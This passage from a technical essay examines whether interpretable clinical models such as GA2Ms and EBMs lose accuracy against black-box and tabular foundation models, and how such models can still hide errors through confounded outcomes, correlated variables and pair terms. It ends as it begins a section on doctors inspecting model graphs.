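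*A Machine Learning Approach for Predicting 30-Day Hospital Readmission* covers patients with diabetes. It averages the size of SHAP values over all patients and claims that this "ensures" that the model doesn't rely on spurious associations. The average shows which variables the model uses most, but someone still has to judge whether the model should use them that way.

Models that people can read in full tend to cover a single operation and use far fewer variables. *Prior year hospital admission predicts 30-day hospital readmission after spine surgery* presents a score of 0 to 30 points with an AUC of 0.79. In its lowest risk group, 2.2% of patients were readmitted, compared with 39.5% in the highest. *Development and Temporal Validation of a Discharge-Based Administrative Data Risk Model* uses logistic regression for patients who had endometrial cancer surgery and reports AUCs of 0.708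 to 0.719. The study deliberately didn't compare this model with more complex ones, so it's unclear how much accuracy, if any, was lost. *Exploring the optimal age for total knee arthroplasty to minimize risk* fits an EBM to predict readmission within 90 days of a knee replacement.

*Heterogeneity-Aware Regression with Nonparametric Estimation and Structured Selection for Hospital Readmission Prediction* (Huling, 2025) tries to keep a more flexible model manageable by dropping variables that don't help. The method lets a variable's effect differ between groups of patients with different diagnoses, and makes the effects more alike for groups with similar risks. On a dataset of 18,096 haematology cases, it had a higher AUC than boosted trees and the lasso, a regression that sets weak weights to zero. Dropping variables leaves less for a reader to check, but separate effects for each group add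 some of that work back. A doctor who had approved the effect of a blood test for patients with anaemia would have to check it again for patients with leukaemia.

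## Whether interpretable models predict less accurately

The readmission model with 4,456 terms ranked patients about as well as the best black-box model in the comparison. Many researchers would have expected it to do worse because of the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability. Caruana and colleagues begin their 2015 paper by saying that the most accurate methods, such as boosted trees and neural networks, usually produce models that nobody can read, while logistic regression and single decision trees are readable but often much less accurate.

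A GA2M can't represent an effect that depends on three variables at once, whereas a black box can represent that effect and anything a GA2M can. With unlimited data, the best black box would therefore be at least as accurate. With only a few thousand patients, it can be less accurate, because its extra flexibility may lead it to fit chance patterns. How much accuracy an interpretable model loses, if any, therefore depends on the data, and researchers have to measure it.

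### The 2015 comparison

Caruana and colleagues tested five methods on both tasks. Two of them were black boxes: a random forest, which averages many decision trees grown on random resamples of the patients, and LogitBoost, an early form of boosted trees. These are the AUCs:

| Task | GA2M | GAM | LogitBoost | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.8576 | 0.8542 | 0.8493 | 0.8460 | 0.8432 |
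| Readmission | 0.7833 | 0.7795 | 0.7835 | 0.7671 | 0.7523 |

The GA2M had the highest AUC for pneumonia and was 0.0002 below the highest for readmission. The differences for pneumonia are small. Given 100 pairs of a patient who died and one who lived, the GA2M would assign the higher risk to the patient who died in about 86 pairs, and logistic regression would in about 84.

The paper gives no standard errors, but a standard formula by Hanley and McNeil can estimate them. About 470 of the 4,352 pneumonia test patients died, which gives each AUC a standard error of about 0.011. The GA2M's true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.836 to 0.879, a range that includes all five results. For readmission, the test set has about 9,000 readmitted patients, so the standard error is only about 0.003.

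However, all the models faced the same test patients, which makes comparisons between them more precise than this. If the test set happened to include many deaths that were hard to predict, every model's AUC would fall together. The standard error of the difference between two AUCs comes from

SE² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂

where r is the correlation between the two AUCs across repeated test sets. Caruana and colleagues don't report r. If it was 0.9, the standard error of a difference for pneumonia would be about 0.005. The GA2M's lead of 0.014 over logistic regression would then be nearly three standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. Its lead of 0.008 over LogitBoost would be less than two, so chance could explain it. For readmission, the lead over logistic regression is clear whatever r was.

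These estimates account only for chance differences in which patients were in the test set. Training on different patients would also have produced somewhat different models. The paper doesn't give the settings for the random forest or LogitBoost, so more careful tuning might have improved those models. Caruana and Lou had also helped develop the GA2M, and developers tend to get the best results from their own method.

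Wang and colleagues later fitted newer versions to the same pneumonia data. Their GAM had an AUC of 0.853, compared with 0.845 for a random forest and 0.850 for XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. This is not independent evidence, because Caruana was a co-author and the patients were the same.

Even logistic regression's simple form may have lowered its accuracy only a little. The model used the medical experts' ranges from the 1990s, and using those ranges lowered the GA2M's AUC by about 0.01. With the same ranges, the GA2M's AUC would be only about 0.004 higher than logistic regression's.

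### Reviews of clinical models

In 2019, Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression for clinical prediction. According to *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology*, they found inconclusive evidence that machine learning was better and a high risk of bias in the models they reviewed.

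The evidence on tabular data has changed little. A 2025 viewpoint, *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, calls the gains from machine learning on such data inconsistent. They depend on factors such as the number of patients, the number of variables and how close to linear the true effects are. The viewpoint argues that better data would help more than a more complex model. In the pneumonia records, for example, no method can recover the heart rates that staff entered as 0.

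*Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* reviews models that predict which stroke patients will do badly even if doctors reopen the blocked artery. Regression models had a mean AUC of 0.83 (range 0.78 to 0.87), and machine-learning models had a mean of 0.81 (range 0.65 to 0.98). The models come from different studies with different patients, so the means can't show which method is better. The wide range among machine-learning models is more informative than the means. The review suggests that small samples and overfitting explain the weak results, and they could also explain the 0.98.

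Logistic regression is a weak baseline for a neural network because it models each variable's effect on the log-odds as a straight line. Generalised additive models (GAMs) can fit curves. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers from many fields that tested both GAMs and neural networks, covering 430 datasets. Neither was consistently better. Neural networks tended to predict better on larger datasets and on those with more variables, though their advantage shrank over the years. When a paper had tried several versions of a model, Doohan and colleagues used the best result, which favours whichever type that paper's researchers had spent more time on.

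### Benchmarks and tabular foundation models

Benchmarks avoid some of these problems by running many methods on the same datasets under the same rules. In *GAM(e) Changer or Not?* (2022), Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues pointed out that developers had mostly evaluated their own GAMs and that a neutral comparison was missing. They tested five GAM-type models on 12 datasets, largely with default settings.

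*Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) is a later, larger study by some of the same researchers. It compared seven GAMs with seven common models on 20 datasets, tuning each model, which took 68,500 runs. Kruschel and colleagues concluded that there is no strict trade-off for tabular data. This is a modest conclusion, since a trade-off can exist on many datasets without being strict. The comparison also wasn't entirely neutral, because one of the GAMs, IGANN, came from a team member, Mathias Kraus.

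*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* covers more datasets but includes no black-box models. On 79 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, the EBM predicted slightly better than the other readable methods, which were mostly too close to rank. This suggests that a hospital can often choose among readable models for reasons other than accuracy. But the study excluded datasets with many missing values, which would rule out a lot of hospital data.

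*TabArena* (2025), a benchmark that its developers keep updating, is less favourable to interpretable models. It rates methods with Elo scores, in which a 400-point lead implies ten wins for every loss. On one of its leaderboards, a tuned EBM scores 1236, compared with 882 for a tuned linear model and 1475 for CatBoost, another boosted-tree program. These scores imply that CatBoost would beat the EBM about 80% of the time, and that the EBM would beat the linear model nearly 90% of the time.

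Elo counts a narrow win the same as a wide one. *TabArena* also estimates how much of a method's error the best method would remove, which is 15.0% on average for the tuned EBM and 7.8% for tuned CatBoost. For a model with an AUC of 0.85, removing 15% of the gap to a perfect score would add about 0.02. By this rough conversion, choosing the EBM over CatBoost lowers AUC by about 0.01.

Spline-based models can also predict well. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested a spline-based GA2M on 300 datasets, where it ranked seventh of 32 methods for classification and eleventh of 29 for predicting quantities. But it has a term for every pair of variables, which for the pneumonia data would mean 1,035 heat maps, compared with the ten that Caruana and colleagues kept.

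The strongest methods in these benchmarks are now tabular foundation models, of which TabPFN is the best known. Developers train them in advance on an enormous number of tables, many of them artificial. A hospital then gives the model its table of past patients and a new patient's data, and the model returns a probability without further training. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average score of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost on 49 classification datasets, with a 95% interval of 0.010 to 0.047 for the difference.

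Newer foundation models are also well ahead of boosted trees. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the model's developers, ranks a version of it first on TabArena. On the same leaderboard, a rival model, EXAONE-Tabular, is 365 Elo points above tuned CatBoost, which implies it would win almost nine out of ten comparisons. *TabAbax* (2026) reports a later leaderboard of 99 methods, in which the foundation model Kumo-Tabular has an average rank of 6.2. The EBM was already behind CatBoost in 2025, so the gap between it and the best black boxes has probably widened.

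Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, tested eight foundation models on 171 classification datasets, eight of them clinical. One model, TabFM, outperformed tuned boosted trees even with half of its layers replaced. But boosted trees are still easier to run. Cannistraci and Vogt describe them as still highly competitive, and warn that foundation models may need more memory and computing power than a hospital's own servers have.

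A foundation model is even harder to check than boosted trees. Its weights contain nothing about asthma in pneumonia patients, because it infers the effect of asthma anew from each table it receives. Given a table of the MedisGroups patients, it would presumably reproduce the asthma pattern, but no curve or rule would show it.

### Many models that are nearly as good

Cynthia Rudin calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Her argument starts from the fact that a limited set of records rarely singles out one best model. Usually many different models fit almost equally well:

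R(ε) = { f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Here f* is the best model, L is the average loss, and ε is the acceptable extra loss. R(ε) contains every model whose average loss is within ε of the best model's. Researchers call it the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to read.

The pneumonia data fit this description. Five quite different methods came within 0.015 of each other in AUC, and many of the variables overlap, so weight can move from one variable to another with little effect on accuracy. Including asthma in a score reduces the average loss by only about 0.0002. If ε is larger than that, the Rashomon set contains models that treat asthma as protective and others that ignore it. Their accuracy is almost no help in deciding between them, so a person has to choose.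 The need for this choice is a stronger reason to read models than the possibility that interpretable ones are just as accurate.

Some older evidence supports Rudin's position. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by David Hand, who found that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of much more complex ones. The remaining gap can still be noticeable. If predictive power means the gain over random guessing, a simple model with 90% of the power of a complex model whose AUC is 0.85 would have an AUC of 0.815.

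Finding a simple model sometimes takes a deliberate search. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) describes a program that searches for XGBoost models that are both accurate and simple. In one example, the task was to predict high-ozone days from 72 variables. The program found a model that used far fewer variables and interactions than one tuned only for accuracy, and performed nearly as well.

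Rudin's argument requires an outcome uncertain enough, or data limited enough, for many models to predict about equally well. That seems likely for pneumonia deaths, which depend on many things that nobody records. The variables must also be meaningful by themselves, because Rudin's claim that a smooth trade-off is atypical is about data of that kind. Researchers must also be able to find the simple model, which can take a lot of computing. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that methods designed to produce small models took significantly longer to train. Rudin adds that researchers who believe in the trade-off often don't try to build an interpretable model.

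Simplifying a model can make it much less accurate. Cannistraci and Vogt shortened foundation models by replacing most of their repeated layers with a single linear step. Accuracy fell only slightly on most datasets, but the largest average loss, 0.128 in AUC, was on an artificial puzzle whose answer is a logical rule that combines several variables. Losses also tended to be larger on larger datasets.

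Which models belong to the Rashomon set also depends on the best model found so far. The GA2M was close to the best of the methods available in 2015. If a foundation model reached an AUC of 0.90 on the pneumonia data, every model in the 2015 table would be far from the best. Rudin and colleagues call it almost "magical" that simple and accurate models exist for so many real datasets, but this pattern comes from the datasets people have tried and might not hold for others.

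A simpler model is not always interpretable. When Cannistraci and Vogt replaced 96% of TabPFN-3's blocks, its AUC on MIMIC-III fell by only 0.009, but people still can't interpret the shortened model.

### Images, free text and long histories

Rudin's argument is weakest where single variables have no meaning on their own. A chest X-ray of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million variables. If the patient stands a centimetre to the left, almost all their values change, but the diagnosis stays the same. A GAM could have a curve for the brightness of each pixel, and a doctor could read every curve without learning anything. Waveforms such as an ECG have the same problem, since the voltage at a given moment means little unless one knows where in the heartbeat it falls.

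Rudin accepts that neural networks have greatly improved image recognition and that interpretability is harder to define for images. She argues that some forms of interpretability can still be built into image models without losing accuracy. But a network that highlights the part of an X-ray it used is interpretable in a much weaker sense than an additive model whose full calculation can be inspected.

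The pneumonia data don't have this problem because people had already read the X-rays. The 46 variables include findings such as fluid around the lung, recorded as yes or no. A hospital could use a neural network to produce these findings and then feed them to a GA2M. The GA2M would still be interpretable, but a finding the network got wrong would look the same as a correct one.

Free text is difficult because its meaning depends on word order. The notes "asthma, no fever" and "fever, no asthma" contain the same words, so a model that only counts words can't tell them apart. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* describes the advantage of machine learning as clear for images and text, but not for data in tables.

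Long histories are a less clear case because people can summarise them. The 2015 readmission data summarised doctors' notes and earlier stays as numbers. The GA2M and LogitBoost used the same numbers, so their tie doesn't show what a model could have learned from the whole record. A neural network that processes every event in order might detect that a patient's creatinine had risen on three successive days. A GA2M can use this only if someone has created a variable for it. But using more of the record doesn't guarantee better predictions. The neural network that Almeida and colleagues trained on doctors' notes as well as other records had an AUC of only 0.72 for readmission.

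### Why a higher AUC can mean a worse model

All these comparisons use past outcomes to judge the models, and this rewards a model for learning unsafe patterns. The hypothetical hospital that sent all its asthmatics to intensive care is an example. These are the AUCs of a model with asthma as its only variable, first with the weight it learned and then with the correct weight for a decision about home treatment:

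| Weight on asthma | On the old records | If every patient stayed at home |
|---|---|---|
| −0.35 (learned) | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| +0.70 (corrected) | 0.49 | 0.54 |

A team that chose the model with the higher AUC on the old records would choose the one that recommends sending asthmatics home. In a full model the difference in AUC would be much smaller, because asthma would be one of dozens of variables, but the unsafe version would still have the higher AUC.

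This also makes the trade-off harder to measure. A black box might beat a GA2M because it captures the disease's effects better, or because it has learned more of the hospital's treatment habits. Boosted trees beat splines on the pneumonia data partly by fitting finer detail, and some of that detail is jumps at round numbers where doctors probably change the treatment. Fitting those jumps raises the AUC on old records but doesn't help doctors decide whom to treat. A tie is equally hard to interpret, since the GA2M that matched the black boxes had learned the asthma pattern too.

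Testing on patients unlike those in the training data is a partial remedy. Dimitriadis and colleagues removed a region from each of 22 datasets, trained models on the rest and tested them on the missing region. They used a search program to look for the regions that were hardest to predict. They compared their spline GA2M with LightGBM, another boosted-tree program, using R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model explains. On average, LightGBM's R² fell by 0.25 more than the GA2M's, and it fell more on 18 of the datasets. Two datasets account for more than half of the average difference, so the GA2M's typical advantage was smaller than the average.

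A hospital that applies its model to younger or sicker patients than before might benefit from this. But Dimitriadis and colleagues changed only which cases the model had seen, and kept the relationship between the variables and the outcome the same. With asthma, that relationship changes once the hospital stops giving asthmatics intensive care. Dimitriadis and colleagues describe shifts in which a misleading correlation breaks down, but they didn't test such shifts.

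### Calibration and net benefit

Even on suitable data, the AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. A hospital that sends patients home when their predicted risk is below 1% also needs that estimate to be accurate. Caruana and colleagues set the baseline of their GA2M so that the average prediction matches the overall death rate, but a model can be right on average and still be wrong for the patients with the lowest risk. They report no calibration results for any of the five models. Random forests tend to overestimate very low risks, because averaging many trees pulls predictions away from 0 and 1. The small differences in AUC could therefore understate the GA2M's advantage or hide a disadvantage, depending on whether it was better or worse calibrated than the other models.

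Net benefit, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed in 2006, combines ranking and calibration by judging the decisions that follow from a model at a threshold t:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1−t)

For pneumonia, n is the number of patients, TP is the number whose predicted risk is above the threshold and who die, and FP is the number above it who survive. The threshold, t, sets how many unneeded admissions the hospital would accept to identify one patient who will die. At a threshold of 10%, t/(1−t) is 1/9, so nine unneeded admissions offset the benefit of identifying one such patient.

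Suppose a well-calibrated model gives these results for 1,000 patients:

| Predicted risk | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 600 | 15 |
| 10% to 20% | 250 | 35 |
| Above 20% | 150 | 60 |

At a threshold of 10%, the hospital admits 400 patients, of whom 95 die and 305 survive. The net benefit is 0.095 − 0.305/9, or 0.061, compared with 0.011 for admitting everyone. If the model halved every prediction, its AUC would stay the same, but the hospital would admit only the 150 patients in the last row. The net benefit would fall to 0.050, which is equivalent to missing 11 more deaths per 1,000 patients with no reduction in unneeded admissions.

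A black-box model with a slightly higher AUC may have no advantage in practice. If it only improves the ranking of patients who are all far above the admission threshold, the hospital admits the same people as before. Even a tiny gain in AUC could matter, though, if it comes from better ranking near the threshold.

Net benefit still depends on the outcomes in the records. With a threshold of 10%, the hypothetical hospital would admit everyone except the asthmatics if it used the learned model, for a net benefit of 0.010 on the old records. With the corrected model it would admit everyone, and the net benefit would be 0.008, because the asthmatics whom intensive care saved count as unneeded admissions. If the calculation used the deaths that would occur at home, the net benefit would still be 0.010 for the learned model but 0.021 for the corrected one.

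## Errors that an interpretable model can still hide

The asthma pattern makes a model more accurate on old records, so testing on those records won't expose it, and someone has to find it by inspecting the model. This was easy in the pneumonia model because asthma had its own graph, which showed it lowering the predicted risk. Other errors are harder to see. An interpretable model shows exactly how it calculates each prediction, but very different curves can produce the same predictions, and some errors don't appear in any curve.

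### Correlated variables

Suppose a hospital records whether patients have asthma and whether they use an inhaler. In its data, every asthmatic patient has an inhaler and nobody else does. Because of the care they received, asthmatics' log odds of death are 0.22 lower than other patients'. These three models fit the data equally well:

| Model | Weight on asthma | Weight on inhaler | Total for an asthmatic |
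|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.22 | 0 | −0.22 |
| B | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| C | +0.30 | −0.52 | −0.22 |

All three models would send the same patients home. A doctor reading model A would probably object to the weight on asthma. In model C, asthma raises the risk, as she would expect, and she might take the weight on the inhaler as a sign that inhalers work.

This can happen even when the variables don't match perfectly. If 10% of the 9,847 pneumonia training patients had asthma and 95% of those had an inhaler, only about 49 asthmatics would not have one. About five of them would die, so the weight on asthma would have a standard error of almost 0.5, too large to distinguish a weight of −0.22 from one of +0.30.

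Statisticians call this problem concurvity. It occurs when some curve hᵢ for one variable is approximately a sum of curves for the others. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, show that for any number Δ, adding Δhᵢ to that variable's curve and subtracting the matching amounts from the others leaves the predictions about the same. Changing model A into model C is an example with Δ = 0.52. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows formally that the separate effects are not identifiable under concurvity. It adds that linear models always have this problem when there are more variables than patients, which could easily happen at a small hospital with detailed records.

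Zhang and colleagues tested neural additive models on artificial data with seven variables, three of which directly affect the outcome. Models trained on those three had an average error of 0.528. When the researchers replaced one of the three with a related variable that had no direct effect, the error was 0.539, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. Someone who saw only the second set of models would wrongly conclude that the replacement variable directly affects the outcome.

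Some training methods discourage correlated curves. Given two identical variables, these methods arbitrarily pick one and ignore the other. If such a method kept the inhaler variable, the graph for asthma would be flat. An EBM would split the effect between the two variables, much as in model B, so each weight would lower the odds by about 10% instead of 20%.

Some evidence suggests that curves can be more stable than this. In *The Quadrilateral Loss*, Di Cecco (2026) compared several ways of fitting additive models, including neural networks and boosted trees, and reports that the methods that converged agreed on the curves. But the main experiments used California house prices with only eight variables, and hospital records usually have many more overlapping variables. Agreement also provides limited reassurance if the methods all divide a shared effect in the same way.

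### Effects hidden in pair terms

In a GA2M, part of a variable's effect can also end up in a pair term. In the next example, asthma lowers the log odds by 0.1 for patients under 65 and by 0.5 for older patients. The two versions of the model make identical predictions:

| Term | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | +0.15 |
| No asthma / asthma | 0 / +0.20 | +0.15 / −0.15 |
| Under 65 / 65 or over | 0 / +0.60 | −0.20 / +0.20 |
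| Pair: no asthma, under 65 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Pair: no asthma, 65 or over | 0 | +0.10 |
| Pair: asthma, under 65 | −0.30 | +0.10 |
| Pair: asthma, 65 or over | −0.70 | −0.10 |

The asthma graph in version 1 shows a higher risk, and the unsafe pattern is in the heat map for asthma and age. In version 2, the asthma graph shows the lower risk.

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, developed a method called purification that turns version 1 into version 2. The idea is that a pair term should contain only what the two single variables can't express. If the four groups of patients are equally large, it works like this:

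1. Take the average of the heat map's row for asthmatics, which is −0.5. Subtract it from the row and add it to the asthma graph, which changes from +0.2 to −0.3.
2. Do the same for each age column, moving its average to the age graph.
3. Repeat until every row and column averages zero, then centre the single-variable graphs by moving their averages to the baseline.

Each step moves an amount from one term to another, so the predictions never change. When the groups differ in size, the method uses weighted averages and may need several rounds, but the amount left to move shrinks at least as fast as if it halved each round.

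EBMs fit the single-variable curves before the pair terms, so they usually need less purification. In an EBM that predicted deaths in intensive care, purification barely changed the age curve but clearly changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, which appeared in many pairs. Some purified curves were also more jagged, because the pair terms had hidden noise.

Purification has no single correct result, because the averages depend on the mix of patients. If 90% of patients both with and without asthma were 65 or over, the purified effect of asthma would be −0.46, and if 90% were younger, it would be −0.14. Lengerich and colleagues tried three ways of weighting the patients and got urea curves that a reader could interpret differently around a value of 50. They consider the true distribution of patients the right choice, but researchers must estimate it from limited data. Purification also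 can't help with asthma and inhalers, since it only moves effects between a pair term and the two variables in that pair.

An interpretable model can display an interaction between two variables without showing whether it is real. Kuskova (2026), in *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?*, argues that this depends on how well the data cover the possible combinations of values. If almost all asthmatics in the records were young, for example, the model's estimate of asthma's effect in old age would be mostly guesswork. Kuskova studied time-series models, but developers can easily check a hospital model for the warning sign she describes by refitting it several times and seeing whether the same interactions come back.

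### Similar accuracy, different curves

Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared nine ways of fitting GAMs without pair terms. They used ten datasets with between 457 and 284,807 cases. Six were medical, including the pneumonia data. The methods were:

- an EBM, and a "best-first" version that always adds the next tree to the variable that reduces the error most;
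- two GAMs made with XGBoost;
- splines;
- FLAM, which penalises differences between neighbouring values and therefore produces flat curves with few steps;
- three versions of logistic regression.

The standard EBM, both XGBoost versions, splines and FLAM had average AUCs of 0.864 to 0.866, but their curves could differ completely. In data on reoffending, the best-first EBM (AUC 0.745) showed no effect of race, while splines (AUC 0.743) showed a strong one. Splines showed risk rising steeply with length of stay, but FLAM showed no effect.

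To find out which curves were right, the researchers needed data where they knew the answer. They kept the real variables and generated artificial outcomes from known GAMs of five types, some smooth and some with jumps. Then they measured how closely each method recovered the true curves, on a scale where the worst method scores 0 and the best 100. These are the results for the pneumonia data, using each method's lowest score across the five types:

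| Method | AUC on real outcomes | Lowest score for recovering true curves |
|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.853 | 40.0 |
| FLAM | 0.853 | 64.4 |
| Splines | 0.852 | 3.6 |
| XGBoost | 0.850 | 60.2 |
| Best-first EBM | 0.847 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | 0.837 | 0 |

Splines were almost as accurate as the EBM, but at their worst they recovered the true curves far less well. Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based GAMs and ranked the EBM first overall, although it recovered the curves less well than FLAM or XGBoost did. Caruana, who helped develop the EBM, co-wrote the paper.

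Some methods hid problems in the data. MIMIC-II, an intensive-care dataset, includes a measure of how well patients' lungs take up oxygen. Doctors usually don't measure it in healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. The EBM and FLAM showed a sharp drop in risk at that value. The spline curve smoothed out the drop and underestimated the risk of patients with nearby values.

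The tree-based methods also showed dips in risk at systolic blood pressures near 175, 200 and 225, which the researchers attribute to treatment thresholds. When the researchers generated outcomes from a smooth curve, these methods still showed a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. Some of the dips in the real data could therefore come from the fitting method rather than from treatment.

### The jumps in the pneumonia age curve

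The age curve of the 2015 pneumonia model is a harder case than asthma, because medical knowledge doesn't settle what it should look like. The curve is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, then rises slowly until 66 and quickly after that. It reaches zero at 70, +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86. It has small jumps at 67 and 86, and the risk appears to fall after 100.

Caruana and colleagues think the jump in risk at 67 may be real because the error bars there are fairly narrow. They suggest it might come from retirement, which could change people's activity, their insurance and how soon they see a doctor. Insurance is a doubtful explanation because Medicare covers most Americans from 65, and better cover should, if anything, lower the risk of death.

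They list five possible explanations for details like these, and each calls for a different analysis:

| Explanation | Analysis | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Refit the model on new patients | The jump disappears or moves |
| Correlation with recorded variables | Refit with and without related variables, such as admission from a nursing home | The jump changes size |
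| Interaction with recorded variables | Fit age curves for separate groups, such as patients with and without cancer | Only some groups have the jump |
| Unmeasured variables | Collect the missing data, such as the treatment each patient got | The jump shrinks after adjustment |
| A real change at that age, such as retirement | Compare countries or periods with different retirement ages | The jump moves with the retirement age |

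The paper proposes only the first of these analyses, and only for the jump at 86, where the error bars are wider. The last two explanations also overlap. The dataset doesn't record retirement or insurance, so if retirement causes the jump at 67, it is also an unmeasured variable.

Overfitting is the easiest of these errors to test for. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, developed a way to sample from the Rashomon set, the set of nearly equally good GAMs. They used it to examine a dip at about 330 in the MIMIC-II oxygen curve. Of 10,000 sampled models, 7,012 had the dip, and some of the others had an upward jump in the same place. The researchers suggest that the models can differ there because that part of the curve contains only about 0.01% of the patients, so its height hardly affects the fit.

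Chang and colleagues found a drop in almost exactly the same place and attributed it to missing values being filled in with the average. The two teams may have divided the variable differently, so both could be right. Still, someone who saw only one curve could easily accept a convincing explanation for a dip that 30% of equally good models don't have. Zhong and colleagues did not test the pneumonia data, but counting how many good models of those data jump at 67 and 86 would be a sensible first check.

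Confidence intervals could also help. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, point out that the resampling behind an EBM's usual error bars is slow and has little theory to support it. They change the training to average the trees instead of adding them up, which lets them calculate how much a curve would vary if they retrained the model on new data. But their proof assumes that the true curves have no sudden jumps and that no region of the data is nearly empty. A real jump at age 86 would break the first assumption, and the lack of patients over 100 could violate the second.

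The fall in predicted risk after age 100 may be due to chance, because there may be too little data. If there were 20 patients over 100 and five of them died, the true death rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. Another explanation, mentioned in the paper, is that people who live that long may be unusually robust. Telling the two explanations apart would take far more centenarians than the dataset contains.

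### Variables that are missing from the model

A reader can at least question a strange jump. When a variable is missing, there is no graph to question.

Sometimes the training method makes a variable look less important than it is. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) describes how this can happen with ordinary boosted trees. If two variables carry nearly the same information, small differences determine which one the first tree uses. That tree removes part of the shared effect from the errors that later trees learn from, which leaves less for the other variable to explain. A different random seed can reverse which variable appears more important without making the model noticeably less accurate.

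Methods that limit the number of variables have the same problem. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) collected the 1,000 best models it found with at most ten variables each, using an artificial dataset of 1,000 correlated variables. Variable 599 often replaced variable 600, and the two had similar importance. If these were wheezing and asthma, a model might include only the first, and a doctor might see only that wheezing slightly lowers the risk.

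Leaving out variables can also make predictions worse for small groups. When Chang and colleagues predicted people's incomes, the best-first EBM's average loss was 5% higher than the standard EBM's overall, but 19% higher for the smallest racial group, which had 271 people. In the reoffending data, its loss was 6% higher for the 31 Asian defendants and 2% lower for the 11 Native American defendants. Results from such small groups are weak evidence, but they show how an overall score can hide large differences between groups.

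An error can also stay hidden because the dataset lacks the relevant variable. The pneumonia team rejected neural networks partly because a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk of death. But the 46 variables in the 2015 model include age and gender, not pregnancy. If pregnant women did get unusually good care, the model would show it only as a slightly lower risk for young patients and for women, or in a pair term for age and gender. Someone reading the graphs might therefore miss an error that was used to argue for interpretable models.

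A missing variable can also change how important the remaining ones appear. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from credit scoring. The share of a person's accounts that carry a balance clearly predicted default when it was the only variable, but after the researchers added other variables, the range of its possible importance included zero.

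One method estimates how important a variable could be when key variables are missing. It considers every model whose loss is below a limit, which the user sets according to how much the missing variables might matter. A hospital could use it to test how far the apparent effect of asthma depends on unrecorded care. The result would be a range, and the hospital would first have to guess how much that care mattered.

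### The wrong outcome

Every curve in an interpretable model can be accurate even though the model predicts the wrong outcome. Suppose 14% of a hospital's 80-year-old patients are readmitted within 30 days and another 2% die at home. Among its 95-year-olds, 12% are readmitted and another 8% die at home. A readmission model will correctly show a lower risk at 95, although 20% of those patients come to harm, compared with 16% at 80. A doctor might well find the curve plausible, since very old patients may prefer not to go back to hospital.

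The readmission data that Caruana and colleagues used miss deaths at home. They also count a newborn who goes home and then falls ill as a readmission, even though the first "admission" was a birth. Both problems come from how the hospital defines the outcome. The graphs show only the resulting risk, so a reader would have to look up the definition in the documentation to find them.

### Averages over different patients

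A risk curve can also be right on average but wrong for a particular group. Suppose that 80% of pneumonia patients with very high creatinine have been on dialysis for years and have a 10.9% risk of death, the same as the average patient. The other 20% have recent kidney failure and a 35% risk. If the model can't distinguish the two groups, it predicts a risk of about 16% for everyone in this range, which is less than half the true risk for the patients with recent kidney failure.

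The pneumonia data include history of renal failure, so a term pairing it with creatinine might separate the two groups. But the 2015 model kept only ten pairs, and it is unlikely to have kept one that matters to few patients. Without that pair, readers can't tell from the creatinine curve whether it describes one kind of patient or averages two.

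## Whether clinicians find the errors when they inspect a model

Many errors show up in an interpretable model's graphs, but they can still do harm if no one recognises them. Two studies at University Hospital Münster in Germany had doctors inspect such models. Other researchers have tested data scientists, members of the public and a language model.

### Twelve doctors and eight graphs

Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, simulated the review a hospital might do before using a model. They trained a GA2M on the MIMIC-III intensive-care records to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of a stay. To make a full review feasible, they limited the model to 34 curves and 34 heat maps, which lowered its AUC from 0.872 (with all 714 variables) to 0.850.

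Twelve doctors from the hospital's anaesthesiology and intensive-care department watched a ten-minute video about the graphs and then worked through eight of them. Half the graphs showed a single variable and half showed a pair. Some used a measurement's average over the 48 hours, and others used its variability. A team that included doctors had chosen four graphs that followed medical knowledge and four that contradicted it.

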